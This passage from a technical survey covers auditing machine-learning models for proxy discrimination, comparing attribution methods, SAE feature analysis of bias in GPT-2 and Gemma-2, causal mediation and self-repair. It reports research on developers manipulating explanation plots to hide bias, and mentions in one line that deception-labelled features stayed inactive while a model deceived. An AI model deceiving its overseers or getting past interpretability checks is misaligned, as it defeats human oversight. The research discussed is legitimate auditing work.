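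| Probabilistic influence | changing only the proxy can change the probability of some output |
| Total effect | changing the proxy changes the probability of some output when other inputs are allowed to respond |

Suppose a model adds two inputs, and the first causes the second to take the opposite value. Changing the first while holding the second fixed changes the output, so the first has influence. If the second is allowed to respond, the sum stays at zero, so the first has no total effect. If instead the model uses only the second input, and that input is a copy of the first, the first has a total effect but no influence. Tschantz notes that cancellation absolves the model under the total-effect definition, which comes from Kilbertus and colleagues.

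Dismissing a cancelled proxy seems right for the lender that subtracts half its inputs, since belonging to group B gives an applicant no advantage, but it seems wrong for the bank that offers loans to people who don't want them. An auditor who finds a cancelled proxy should therefore check who receives the favourable decisions before dismissing it.

Tschantz also warns that all four definitions may be too sensitive in practice. Some algorithms use any input even slightly associated with the outcome, so "a low-level use may occur for all the available features". Ridge regression tends to do this because it shrinks an input's weight without normally setting it to zero. Tschantz suggests auditors prioritise inputs by the size of their use. This works if a few inputs dominate, but the lender's model uses all 50 inputs equally, so the auditor would have to rank groups of inputs instead.

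A test in a draft Colorado insurance regulation has the same weakness. As *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* describes it, the auditor fits one model of the outcome with the protected attribute and one without, and treats any input whose coefficient shifts as a possible contributor to unfair discrimination. (The US Federal Trade Commission used this logic in 2007 to examine whether credit-based insurance scores stood in for race.) Suppose belonging to group B raises the lender's true outcome by 1, and the 50 inputs have no effect of their own. In a large sample, an ordinary linear regression that includes the group gives every input a coefficient of zero. Without the group, each coefficient rises to only 0.033, so an auditor looking for one large shift won't find it, even though the inputs together recreate a third of the gap between the groups.

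### Plots and indispensable inputs

Insurance regulators in the United States often examine models using partial dependence plots. To draw one for a driver's age, an analyst sets the age to 20 in every customer's record, averages the model's predictions, then repeats this for 21, 22 and so on. An attribute that the model doesn't receive has no plot. Each of the lender's 50 inputs would have a plot showing a gently sloping line. Moving 0.2 along any one of these lines would change the total by 2% of the average difference between the groups.

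When inputs are correlated, the analyst's substitutions also create people who don't exist, such as 20-year-olds with decades of driving experience, and the average includes the predictions for them. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) showed that a developer can exploit this to make a plot look neutral while leaving most predictions for real people unchanged. The paper did so for age in French car insurance data and for age and race in American data on reoffending.

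The correlations don't have to be strong. Xin and colleagues also simulated a model with six inputs, each pair correlated at 0.3. After the manipulation, the model kept about 92% of its original predictions. The plot of an input that mattered became much flatter, while an input with no effect on the true outcome appeared to have a large effect.

These experiments show what a dishonest developer could do when the auditor can't inspect the code. Earlier research found that developers can manipulate Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, in a similar way. The experiments don't measure how often plots mislead auditors of honest models, but Xin and colleagues point out that a flat plot can also arise innocently, when opposite trends in two parts of the data average out. They advise against using partial dependence plots to validate non-discrimination. Huang and Hooker, in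 an article for managers, recommend examining the model's outputs for real groups of customers. For the lender, that would reveal the approval rates of 24% and 76%.

In *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity*, Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026) look for the inputs that are indispensable to a decision. They trained a neural network on 19 yes/no inputs to predict whether people in technology jobs would seek mental health treatment. They define an explanation as a minimal set of a person's answers that guarantees the prediction whatever the remaining answers are, and call a prediction biased if every possible explanation includes gender. This was true of 393 of the 1,257 predictions, or 31%. Family history of mental illness was indispensable in 627.

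The guarantee is stronger than anything a plot offers because it covers every combination of the remaining answers. For a single yes/no input, though, the test is just to flip that input and check whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the person's other 18 answers are enough to guarantee the prediction. The method could find gender here because gender was one of the inputs. If Sonna and colleagues had left it out, gender could never have been indispensable, however well the other answers revealed it.

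Changing one weak proxy also rarely changes a decision. Suppose the lender converts each of its 50 inputs to a "yes" if it is above the overall average and a "no" if it is below, and approves applicants with at least 26 yeses. This model approves about 24% of group A and 66% of group B. In about 81% of its decisions, no single changed answer would reverse the outcome.

### The risk of always finding a proxy

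If auditors can test any combination of inputs, they may always find a proxy, whatever the model. Tschantz calls this "proxy fishing" and shows that auditors have many choices even before they combine inputs. For example, an association between an input and the protected attribute might be absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta, so the finding depends on which population the auditor chooses. Tschantz concludes that a precise ban on proxy discrimination would have to use an artificially narrow definition or "disallow almost all classification".

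Part of this worry is statistical. Suppose the lender's 50 inputs are unrelated to group membership, and the auditor has data on 200 people. By chance, about 25 of the inputs will be slightly higher for group B in this sample. The sum of those 25 will have an association of about 0.08 and an influence of about 0.5, so it will exceed both 0.05 thresholds. With 2,000 people, the association drops to about 0.008. The auditor can also choose the combination using one set of people and test it on another, where a chance association will mostly disappear. Testing only the model's complete score avoids the search but misses proxies that cancel each other out.

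Fresh data won't remove associations that are real but trivial, and a segregated society may have many of them. Datta and colleagues respond by requiring that the proxy predict the attribute and the attribute predict the proxy. The lender's full list of 50 values reveals a good deal about an applicant's group, but the group reveals very little about the list, so the list hardly counts as a proxy. The approval decision computed from the list has an association of 0.11 by their measure. Tschantz replies that the definition is still broad. If a gym has separate locker rooms for men and women, the room a member uses is a proxy for sex, even in a model that predicts which exit the member will use.

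Requiring influence as well as association excludes inputs that the model ignores. An auditor can also require a difference in the final decisions. Tschantz reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has a policy of bringing cases only when the overall selection process has a disparate impact, although private plaintiffs don't have to meet that condition. Such a policy focuses on models that produce unequal results, but an auditor who followed it would miss the bank that balanced its figures with unwanted offers.

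Some proxies also have a legitimate purpose. Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt one input and search for proxies which that input doesn't explain. They tested this on a linear approximation of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Once they exempted gang membership, every remaining proxy had an association with race below 0.033. In the crime model with 90 inputs, exempting any one input made little difference, because related inputs still formed proxies nearly as strong. A developer defending such a model would have to justify the whole combination of inputs.

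## Scoring features one by one with attribution methods

The proxy tests above search over combinations of inputs, whereas attribution methods score each feature separately. People mostly read the top of the resulting list. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers, all of whom used such lists in their work.

### Three ways to compute a score

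An attribution score compares the input with a baseline, a reference input that lacks whatever the score should explain. The cheapest method multiplies the difference between the two by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when a feature moves slightly:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Here x is the input, x′ the baseline and F the model's output. With a baseline of zero, this is gradient times activation. Most SAE features are off at any given moment, and a zero baseline gives every feature that is off a score of zero, even if its absence matters. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) therefore used average activations as the baseline.

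An auditor asking about a concept needs a different baseline, which is the same application with the concept changed. In the interview model with 200 weak features, every feature has a gradient of 0.05 and changing the applicant's group moves each feature by 0.1, so each feature scores 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005.

Gradients fail where the output has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x scores zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

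IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For a real network, software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at roughly 20 to 300 points along the line.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives the equivalent formula

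φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [f(S) − f(S without i)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that includes i, n is the number of features, and f(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. With 200 features there are about 10⁶⁰ such sets, so software has to sample them. SHAP, the most popular family of these methods, comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which also shows how to use a regression to estimate all the values at once.

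Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on simple functions. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first input goes from 0 to 1 while the second goes from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change in output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path between the two points. The Shapley values are ½ each, because the inputs are changed one at a time and, in either order, the output rises only when the second change is made. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

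### Completeness

A method is complete if its scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both have this property. A single gradient generally doesn't unless the model is linear, in which case all three methods give the same scores.

The interview model shows the difference. Its logit is linear in the features, but its probability isn't. In the table, the concept raises an applicant's chance of an invitation from 50% to 73.1%, and the gradient is measured at 73.1%.

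| Method | Logit: each feature | Logit: sum | Probability: each feature | Probability: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference | 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.00098 | 0.197 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.00116 | 0.231 |
| Shapley values | 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.00116 | 0.231 |
| Actual change in output | | 1.0 | | 0.231 |

Gradients understate the change in probability by 15% here, because the logistic curve is flatter at 73% than at 50%. For an applicant whose probability is close to 100%, they would understate the change by about 40%. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in the model's output, and using more points along the line if they don't.

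### Short lists and split features

When 200 weak features each score 0.005, the 20 highest scores cover 10% of the total effect of 1.0. In the model with one strong feature, the first score alone would cover all of it. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports a more informative measure, the smallest number of SAE features that accounts for 50%, 80% and 90% of the total absolute attribution. For the 200 weak features, these numbers would be 100, 160 and 180.

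Common tools make the problem worse, since they don't use the concept-changed copy as the baseline. As Okeson and colleagues describe, they score each person against the data in general, take absolute values, average over everyone and rank the features. In the interview model, ordinary differences between applicants are much larger than the shift caused by the concept, so each feature averages about 0.04 on such a list. A feature with the same weight and no connection to the concept would also average 0.04. To isolate the concept's share, an auditor can keep the signs, average the scores within each group and subtract, which gives 0.005 again. (The developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed wanted better ways to combine related features.)

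The size of a score also depends on how finely the features are divided. Replacing one feature with k identical copies, each with 1/k of the weight, leaves the model's outputs unchanged but gives each copy only 1/k of the original score. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) derives the case of two perfectly correlated features, where the Shapley value falls by half. Splitting the strong feature into 200 copies would turn its score of 1.0 into 200 scores of 0.005. Scoring a feature by removing it and refitting the model has an even larger problem. *Feature Importance* (2023) points out that this method gives a feature with a perfect duplicate an importance of zero, since the duplicate supplies the same information.

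SAEs can also split concepts, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) note in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Suppose a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with ten specialised ones, each active on a tenth of the prompts. Each specialised feature scores as high as the general one when it is active, but its average over all prompts is only a tenth as high.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that a harmless-looking change to the data, grouping a continuous input into bins, can substantially change the input's SHAP importance even when the classifier stays the same. In a follow-up, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), binning changed between 0.8% and 5.8% of predicted classes but gave a large majority of cases materially different SHAP scores. The feature rankings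 barely changed, which is reassuring if a few features dominate, but less so if 200 features have equal influence, because their ranking is arbitrary to begin with.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of collinear features can be both faithful to the model and stable across retraining.

### What the sum can recover

In practice, the scores are estimates. Suppose each of the 200 scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The true value of 0.005 is then half a standard deviation from zero, so no single score is distinguishable from zero, and about 62 of the 200 will have the wrong sign. The errors largely cancel in the sum. Their combined standard deviation is 0.01 × √200 ≈ 0.14, so the total of 1.0 is about seven standard errors above zero.

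This works only if the auditor keeps every feature and the sign of every estimate. The 20 highest estimates will add up to about 0.45, even though these features carry only 0.1 of the effect, because picking the highest estimates favors features whose errors happened to be positive. Re-estimating the same 20 features on new data would give about 0.1. Adding up absolute values is just as misleading, since it gives about 1.8 here and would give about 1.6 if the concept had no effect.

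Errors shared by all the scores add up instead of cancelling. An error of 0.003 in the same direction in each of the 200 scores shifts the total by 0.6, so an effect of 1.0 could appear as 0.4. An error that small is hard to spot in any one score, and repeating the same calculation won't reveal it. The shortfall in the probability column above is an error of this kind, because the flatter curve lowers all 200 scores together.

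Errors in practice can be much larger than those assumed here. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared the predicted and actual effects of 4,893 single-feature edits in a grammar task, each of which changed the output by at least 0.034 logits. The standard method's median error was 0.07 logits.

The auditor can check the sum of all the scores against the model's actual outputs with two runs, but the paired test has already measured that total. Adding up scores is more useful for groups of features. Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, scored the inputs to a chemistry model and found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction, and all other pairs −3%. An auditor could similarly add up the scores for one layer, or for all the inputs that describe an applicant's education.

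Group scores can be wrong even when they add up to the correct total, because an overestimate in one group can offset an underestimate in another. Retraining the model may also change the group scores. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) added two redundant inputs and two irrelevant ones to a dataset and retrained the network. The SHAP scores of the related inputs did not sum to the original values. When features interact, the effect of removing a group can also differ from the sum of its scores.

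### The impossibility theorem

A score near zero also doesn't establish that changing the feature would make no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be worthless. The paper cites an analysis of cancer trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

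The setting is a user who wants to know how the output responds as one feature varies within a small distance of its current value. The user has two hypotheses, such as "the output stays flat" and "the output rises", and has to choose between them using only the attribution scores. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.
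2. The feature can take a continuous range of values around the current one, and the baseline puts some weight outside the small neighbourhood in question.
3. The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that follow either hypothesis inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, any rule for choosing between the hypotheses satisfies

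specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both rates refer to the worst case among the possible models. Flipping a coin does as well.

Completeness ties the score to the output at a distant baseline, but the user is asking how the model behaves near the input. For a model with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness forces the score to be F(1) − F(0). The functions F(x) = 0, F(x) = |x − 0.5| and F(x) = −|x − 0.5| therefore all give a score of zero. Yet raising x slightly above 1 leaves the first output unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third.

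Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on trained networks, which could be easier to explain than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the attributions to predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images.

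The theorem doesn't cover every use of attribution. Linear models don't meet its third condition, so it doesn't apply to the scores of 0.005 for the interview model's logit. Gradients remain reliable for very small changes. A user who wants to know the total difference in output between an input and its baseline can also add up the scores, because completeness guarantees that they sum to that difference.

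For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, sample n values of the feature at random and check whether any of them changes the output by more than ε. If a change of one unit in the feature can change the output by at most L, and the samples range over a distance δ, this test never raises a false alarm and detects a real sensitivity with probability of at least

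1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for 90% detection with one feature. For ten features that may act jointly, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, and at the same rate 200 features would need about 10⁸⁰. A blind search is therefore infeasible when influence is diffuse. The paired test avoids the search because the auditor specifies the change in advance, and it needs only two runs per applicant.

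### Removing the top-scoring features from Gemma-2

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether attribution scores could locate the features behind stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B. They had the model assign a race or gender to each item in lists of eight names, to test recognition, and lists of eight professions, to reveal stereotypes. In a third task, the model assigned a level of education to each profession.

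They then selected the top 100 SAE features per layer in two ways. One used integrated gradients to find the features that most affected the model's label. The other used correlation to find the features whose activity best tracked the demographic category. They set the selected features to zero and repeated the tasks. They measured stereotyping with KL divergence, which is zero when the model's labels match a reference distribution and grows as the labels move away from it. The reference was an even split for race and gender.

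| Features selected from | Selected by | Correct labels for names | Stereotyping of professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, before removal | | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race of names | attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race of names | correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race of professions | attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Race of professions | correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| Gender, before removal | | 87.3% | 0.686 |
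| Gender of names | attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender of names | correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Gender of professions | attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| Gender of professions | correlation | 87.6% | 0.690 |

For race, removing the features chosen by attribution worked clearly better than removing features that correlated with race. Removing the set that attribution found using names cut stereotyping by 34% and lowered recognition by 2 percentage points, while removing the correlated features increased stereotyping. The effects for gender were small.

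The education task reversed the pattern. The reference was the distribution of qualifications in US labour statistics. Removing the correlated features lowered the divergence by 30.7%, while removing the features chosen by attribution raised it by 75.5%, from 1.692 to 2.969. Shan and Mueller call this failure "prior collapse", because the model fell back on its most common answer. It went from assigning teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's degree 25% of the time to always choosing a bachelor's degree. The features chosen by attribution did matter to the answer, but they included the ones the model needed to tell professions apart.

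Other results also make it hard to conclude that the stereotypes reside in the selected features. When Shan and Mueller had the model write the label before the word instead of after it, removing race features increased racial stereotyping, whichever method selected them. In a pronoun test where the right answer contradicts a gender stereotype, removing features selected by attribution raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%, but removing those selected by correlation raised it almost as much, to 78.6%. They did not report a comparison with removing randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the change comes from removing so many at once.

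In most layers, the top 100 features accounted for 75–85% of the total absolute attribution, though in the first layer they accounted for only about 30%. Even so, 100 features per layer is well over a thousand in the whole network. The top-scoring features responded to dates, numbers, technical terms and computer code, so an auditor searching the feature labels for "race" or "gender" would have missed them. Shan and Mueller suggest that such features stand in for formality and competence.

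### Features that correlate and features that matter

Guo and colleagues explain why correlation can be a poor guide to the effect of editing a feature. Ordinary prompts only show how a model's output changes when its activations move in the directions in which they naturally vary, and editing a feature usually moves them in another direction. Guo and colleagues prove that data from ordinary prompts then cannot determine the size or even the sign of the edit's effect without further assumptions about the model.

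In their simplest example, two internal values are always equal, and the model uses only the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but editing it doesn't change the output. Diffuse influence causes a milder version of this problem. Suppose half the applicants to the interview model belong to each group, and an auditor regresses the logit on a single feature. The feature's true weight is 0.05, but the regression gives 0.075 because the other 199 features tend to be higher when this one is. If every pair of features also correlates at 0.05 within each group, the regression gives 0.57, more than eleven times the true weight.

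The gap was larger still in the four language models tested. For features that an observational method had selected, the gradient-based effect was typically 3–5% of what a probe implied. Gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change for 91–97% of single-feature ablations that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for probes. Gradients remained accurate for moderate edits but failed for most features at five times their maximum normal activation.

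Xie and Al-Moubayed obtained much less encouraging results for attribution. They scored SAE features in GPT-2 Small on the sentiment of film reviews. On a nonlinear classifier, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradients correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but they correlated with the measured effects of editing the features at only 0.20 to 0.28. Agreement between methods was therefore little evidence that any of them was right. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Guo and colleagues took the gradients of the language model's own output, whereas Xie and Al-Moubayed scored features for a separate classifier trained on the activations, then tested those scores against the language model.

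They also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a clause that expressed sentiment, SHAP identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the only sentiment word, its AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance, although the model's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suspect that a deletion changes many features by too little to detect. They didn't test this directly, but it is what we would expect if influence were diffuse.

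### Four readings of a list with no strong feature

When an attribution method returns only small scores, the decision may not depend on the concept, or it may depend on the concept through many weak features. There may also be a few strong features that have misleading labels or belong to a different dictionary. Or the influence may lie in the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

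An auditor can tell the four explanations apart with activation patching between an application and its concept-changed copy, ideally by moving the whole activation first. If this doesn't reproduce the effect, the influence bypasses that layer or position, and no dictionary trained there could reveal it. If it does, the four explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Change the concept in the input | Move all SAE features together | Move the few strongest, ignoring labels | Move only the residual |
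|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Diffuse dependence | effect | most of it | little | little |
| Wrong labels or dictionary | effect | most of it | most of it, here or in another dictionary | little |
| Influence in the residual | effect | little | little | most of it |

The first column separates no dependence from everything else, provided the paired test had enough pairs to detect an effect worth worrying about.

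Telling whether a decision depends on many weak features or the features are just badly labelled requires ranking them by their effects and ignoring their descriptions. A label is based on the texts that activate a feature, so it can misdescribe what the feature does. Researchers have seen features labelled for deception stay inactive while a model deceived. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a related failure in which a feature points in exactly the right direction but never activates when the concept is present.

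A bad dictionary is harder to rule out. If a second SAE, of another size or trained on more relevant text, concentrates the effect in a few features, then the first SAE had split it up. If several dictionaries all spread the effect out, diffuse dependence becomes more likely, though another dictionary might still do better. Shan and Mueller found an extreme case with Llama models, where features from the available SAEs had attribution scores at or near zero. The smaller Llama model still labelled the gender of about 88% of names correctly, so the low scores reflected a problem with the SAEs or the scoring.

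The last column matters because the residual can contain more than noise. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) found evidence that it can carry enough information to produce a behaviour even when the selected features don't. More than one explanation can also be true at once. If moving the features reproduces 0.6 of an effect of 1.0 and moving the residual reproduces 0.3, the auditor should report both figures, along with the 0.1 that neither accounts for.

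## Removing features and components, singly and together

An attribution score predicts the effect of changing a feature. An auditor can also measure that effect by changing the feature and rerunning the model. This takes many more runs, and the results are easy to misread because the effects of removing parts one at a time often don't add up to the effect of removing them together.

### Direct and indirect effects

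Vig and colleagues explain causal mediation analysis with the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. These patients take aspirin, which also affects their illness. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator. In a neural network, the mediator can be a neuron, an attention head or any set of parts.

Let x₀ be the original input, x₁ the same input with the concept changed, and Y the model's output. Then

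total effect = Y(x₁) − Y(x₀)

indirect effect = Y(x₀, with z set to its value under x₁) − Y(x₀)

direct effect = Y(x₁, with z held at its value under x₀) − Y(x₀)

Measuring them takes four runs per input:

1. Run the model on x₀ and save the output and the value of z.
2. Do the same for x₁. The difference between the outputs is the total effect.
3. Run x₀ again, but insert the value of z saved from x₁. The change from the first output is the indirect effect.
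4. Run x₁ again, but insert the value of z saved from x₀. The difference from the first output is the direct effect.

The experimenter then repeats the last two steps for every part of interest and averages over many inputs. A model can process the same sentence under any intervention, whereas medical researchers can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so they need assumptions to fill in the missing outcome.

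In the interview model with 200 weak features, a single feature has an indirect effect of 0.005 on the logit, and the direct effect that bypasses it is 0.995. For a set of 100 features, both effects are 0.5. The two effects add up to the total effect because the logit is a plain sum, but they may not in a real network.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

In 2020, Vig and colleagues used this method to look for gender bias inside the language model GPT-2. They combined 17 templates, such as "The [profession] said that", with 169 professions to make 2,873 sentences. They replaced each profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype, and measured how the ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities changed. Because this ratio varied greatly between sentences, they divided each change by the original ratio. On this scale, the earlier nurse sentence has a total effect of 13.1/0.14 −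 1, or about 92.6.

The average total effect was 112.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the dependence came from training. Patching all the neurons at the profession's position reproduces the total effect by definition, but patching only the top-ranked 4% also matched it. Of those neurons, 57% were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

Vig and colleagues tested attention heads with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", comparing the probabilities of "was caring" and "was screaming". Changing "she" to "he" should make the pronoun more likely to refer to the farmer. Patching ten of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. They concluded that gender bias was sparse, meaning that a small part of the network accounted for most of it.

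"Sparse" is relative here, since GPT-2 Small has 768 neurons in each of its 12 layers and in its embeddings, and 4% of them is about 400. The remaining parts can still matter even when a subset matches the full effect, because many of them reduced the effect. Suppose ten heads contribute 0.1 each, 67 others contribute 0.01 each, and another 67 contribute −0.01 each. The ten heads match the total of 1.0, but the others still add 0.67 and subtract 0.67.

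When Vig and colleagues patched the neurons in GPT-2 Small one at a time, their indirect effects summed to 4.0, but patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons amplify one another's effects. But some of this gap could come from measuring effects as ratios. Suppose 1,000 neurons each raise the ratio by 0.4%, whatever the others do. Their separate effects sum to 4.0, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.004¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 54, which is a joint effect of 53 after subtracting 1. On a logarithmic scale, their separate effects would add up to their joint effect.

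The scale doesn't explain everything. The same calculation predicts a joint effect of about 17 for the largest GPT-2, but the measured effect was 225.2. For a small distilled version, it predicts about 900, but the measured effect was 130.9. Vig and colleagues also report that their findings hold under other measures of bias. For attention heads, the sum was within 0.7% to 11.3% of the joint effect. The total effect in GPT-2 Small was only about 0.25 in that experiment, too small for much compounding.

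How concentrated the influence looked also depended on the concept and the measure. When the researchers replaced professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effect in GPT-2 Medium was spread much more evenly across the layers. In a version of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, a few attention heads stood out under one way of scoring the answers but not under another.

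*What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) applied the same analysis to debiased models. One debiasing method trained the model on text with gendered words swapped, and the other used more dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. The average total effect fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with swapping and to 1.86 with dropout. The neurons that changed most were in the first two layers, counting the embeddings, which fits the earlier result.

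However, training the original model to detect toxic comments lowered the total effect to 0.12, without any debiasing. On one test of associations between gender and academic subjects, GPT-2's bias score rose from about zero to about 0.85 after either debiasing method. Jeoung and Diesner recommend using more than one measure of bias. Their layer results also need a cautious reading, because the layers that training changes most aren't necessarily the ones that carried the bias.

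### Redundant and complementary carriers

In an earlier example, an application signalled race in two ways, either of which was enough to sway the model. Features inside a network can be redundant in the same way. Suppose features A and B both carry a concept that adds 1.0 to the logit. To remove one of these features, the experimenter starts from the run with the concept and inserts the feature's value from the run without the concept. Restoring a feature is the reverse, with its value from the run with the concept inserted into the run without the concept.

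| Size of the change in the logit | Either is enough | Both are needed | Effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A only | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Remove B only | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Remove both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Restore A only | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore B only | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum of single removals | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum of single restorations | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

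If either of two features is enough to produce a decision, an auditor who only removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Restoring them one at a time leads to the same wrong conclusion when the decision needs both. Running both tests distinguishes these cases, but only testing the features together gives the size of their effect.

Direct and indirect effects give the same information as removing and restoring a component. The indirect effect of A is the result of restoring it, and the total effect minus the direct effect is the result of removing it. When either carrier is enough on its own, A's direct and indirect effects are both 1.0, so they sum to twice the total effect. The two effects sum to zero when both carriers are needed. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects roughly summed to the total effect for the strongest heads in GPT-2 Small, which is evidence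 against strong redundancy between those heads and the rest of the network.

Testing pairs may also fail when there are more than two carriers. If any one of three carriers is enough, removing two of them still changes nothing. A set of 200 features has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples, so the auditor needs a way to choose which groups to test.

### Self-repair

In the table, both carriers are active all the time. A network can also contain a backup that contributes little until something else fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give a minimal example in which the output is

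y = x + f

where x normally has the value u. If the backup f is zero while x is intact and becomes u when x is missing, removing x leaves the output at u. An attribution method applied to the intact network would give the backup no credit, and a single removal would give x no credit.

They looked for this behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they measured how much each layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Then they removed each layer by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and measured how far the logit fell.

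Removing a layer should lower the preferred answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since later layers lose an input too. For most layers, the logit fell by less. After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late perceptron layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer there that contributed 1.0 would therefore appear to contribute about 0.3 in a removal test.

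Other researchers had suspected that dropout caused models to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for them to develop.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

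If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the correct word's logit rose after the removal.

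Part of the effect comes from LayerNorm rather than from backups. Before a transformer produces its output, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves every remaining contribution larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate, with some reservations about the measurement, that this rescaling accounts for around 30% of a head's direct contribution across many layers.

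The result depends on how a component is removed. For one head in a small model, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of words to which the head contributed most. Setting the head's output to zero shrank the residual stream every time, compared with 98.75% of the time when they substituted an average value and 90.66% when they substituted a value from other text. For another head, zeroing could raise the correct word's logit even where the head had been helping to predict that word. They suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm scaling factor fixed.

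They also argue that self-repair is a limited problem for researchers who only want to find the important parts of a network. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after a large reduction in their measured effects. This argument is much weaker when influence is diffuse. If self-repair hid 70% of a feature's effect of 0.005, only 0.0015 would remain, and if repair varied between features, it could change their ranking. It is less clear whether networks compensate for such small losses, since the evidence for self-repair comes mostly from whole layers and from heads in the cases where they contributed most.

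### How close effects come to adding up

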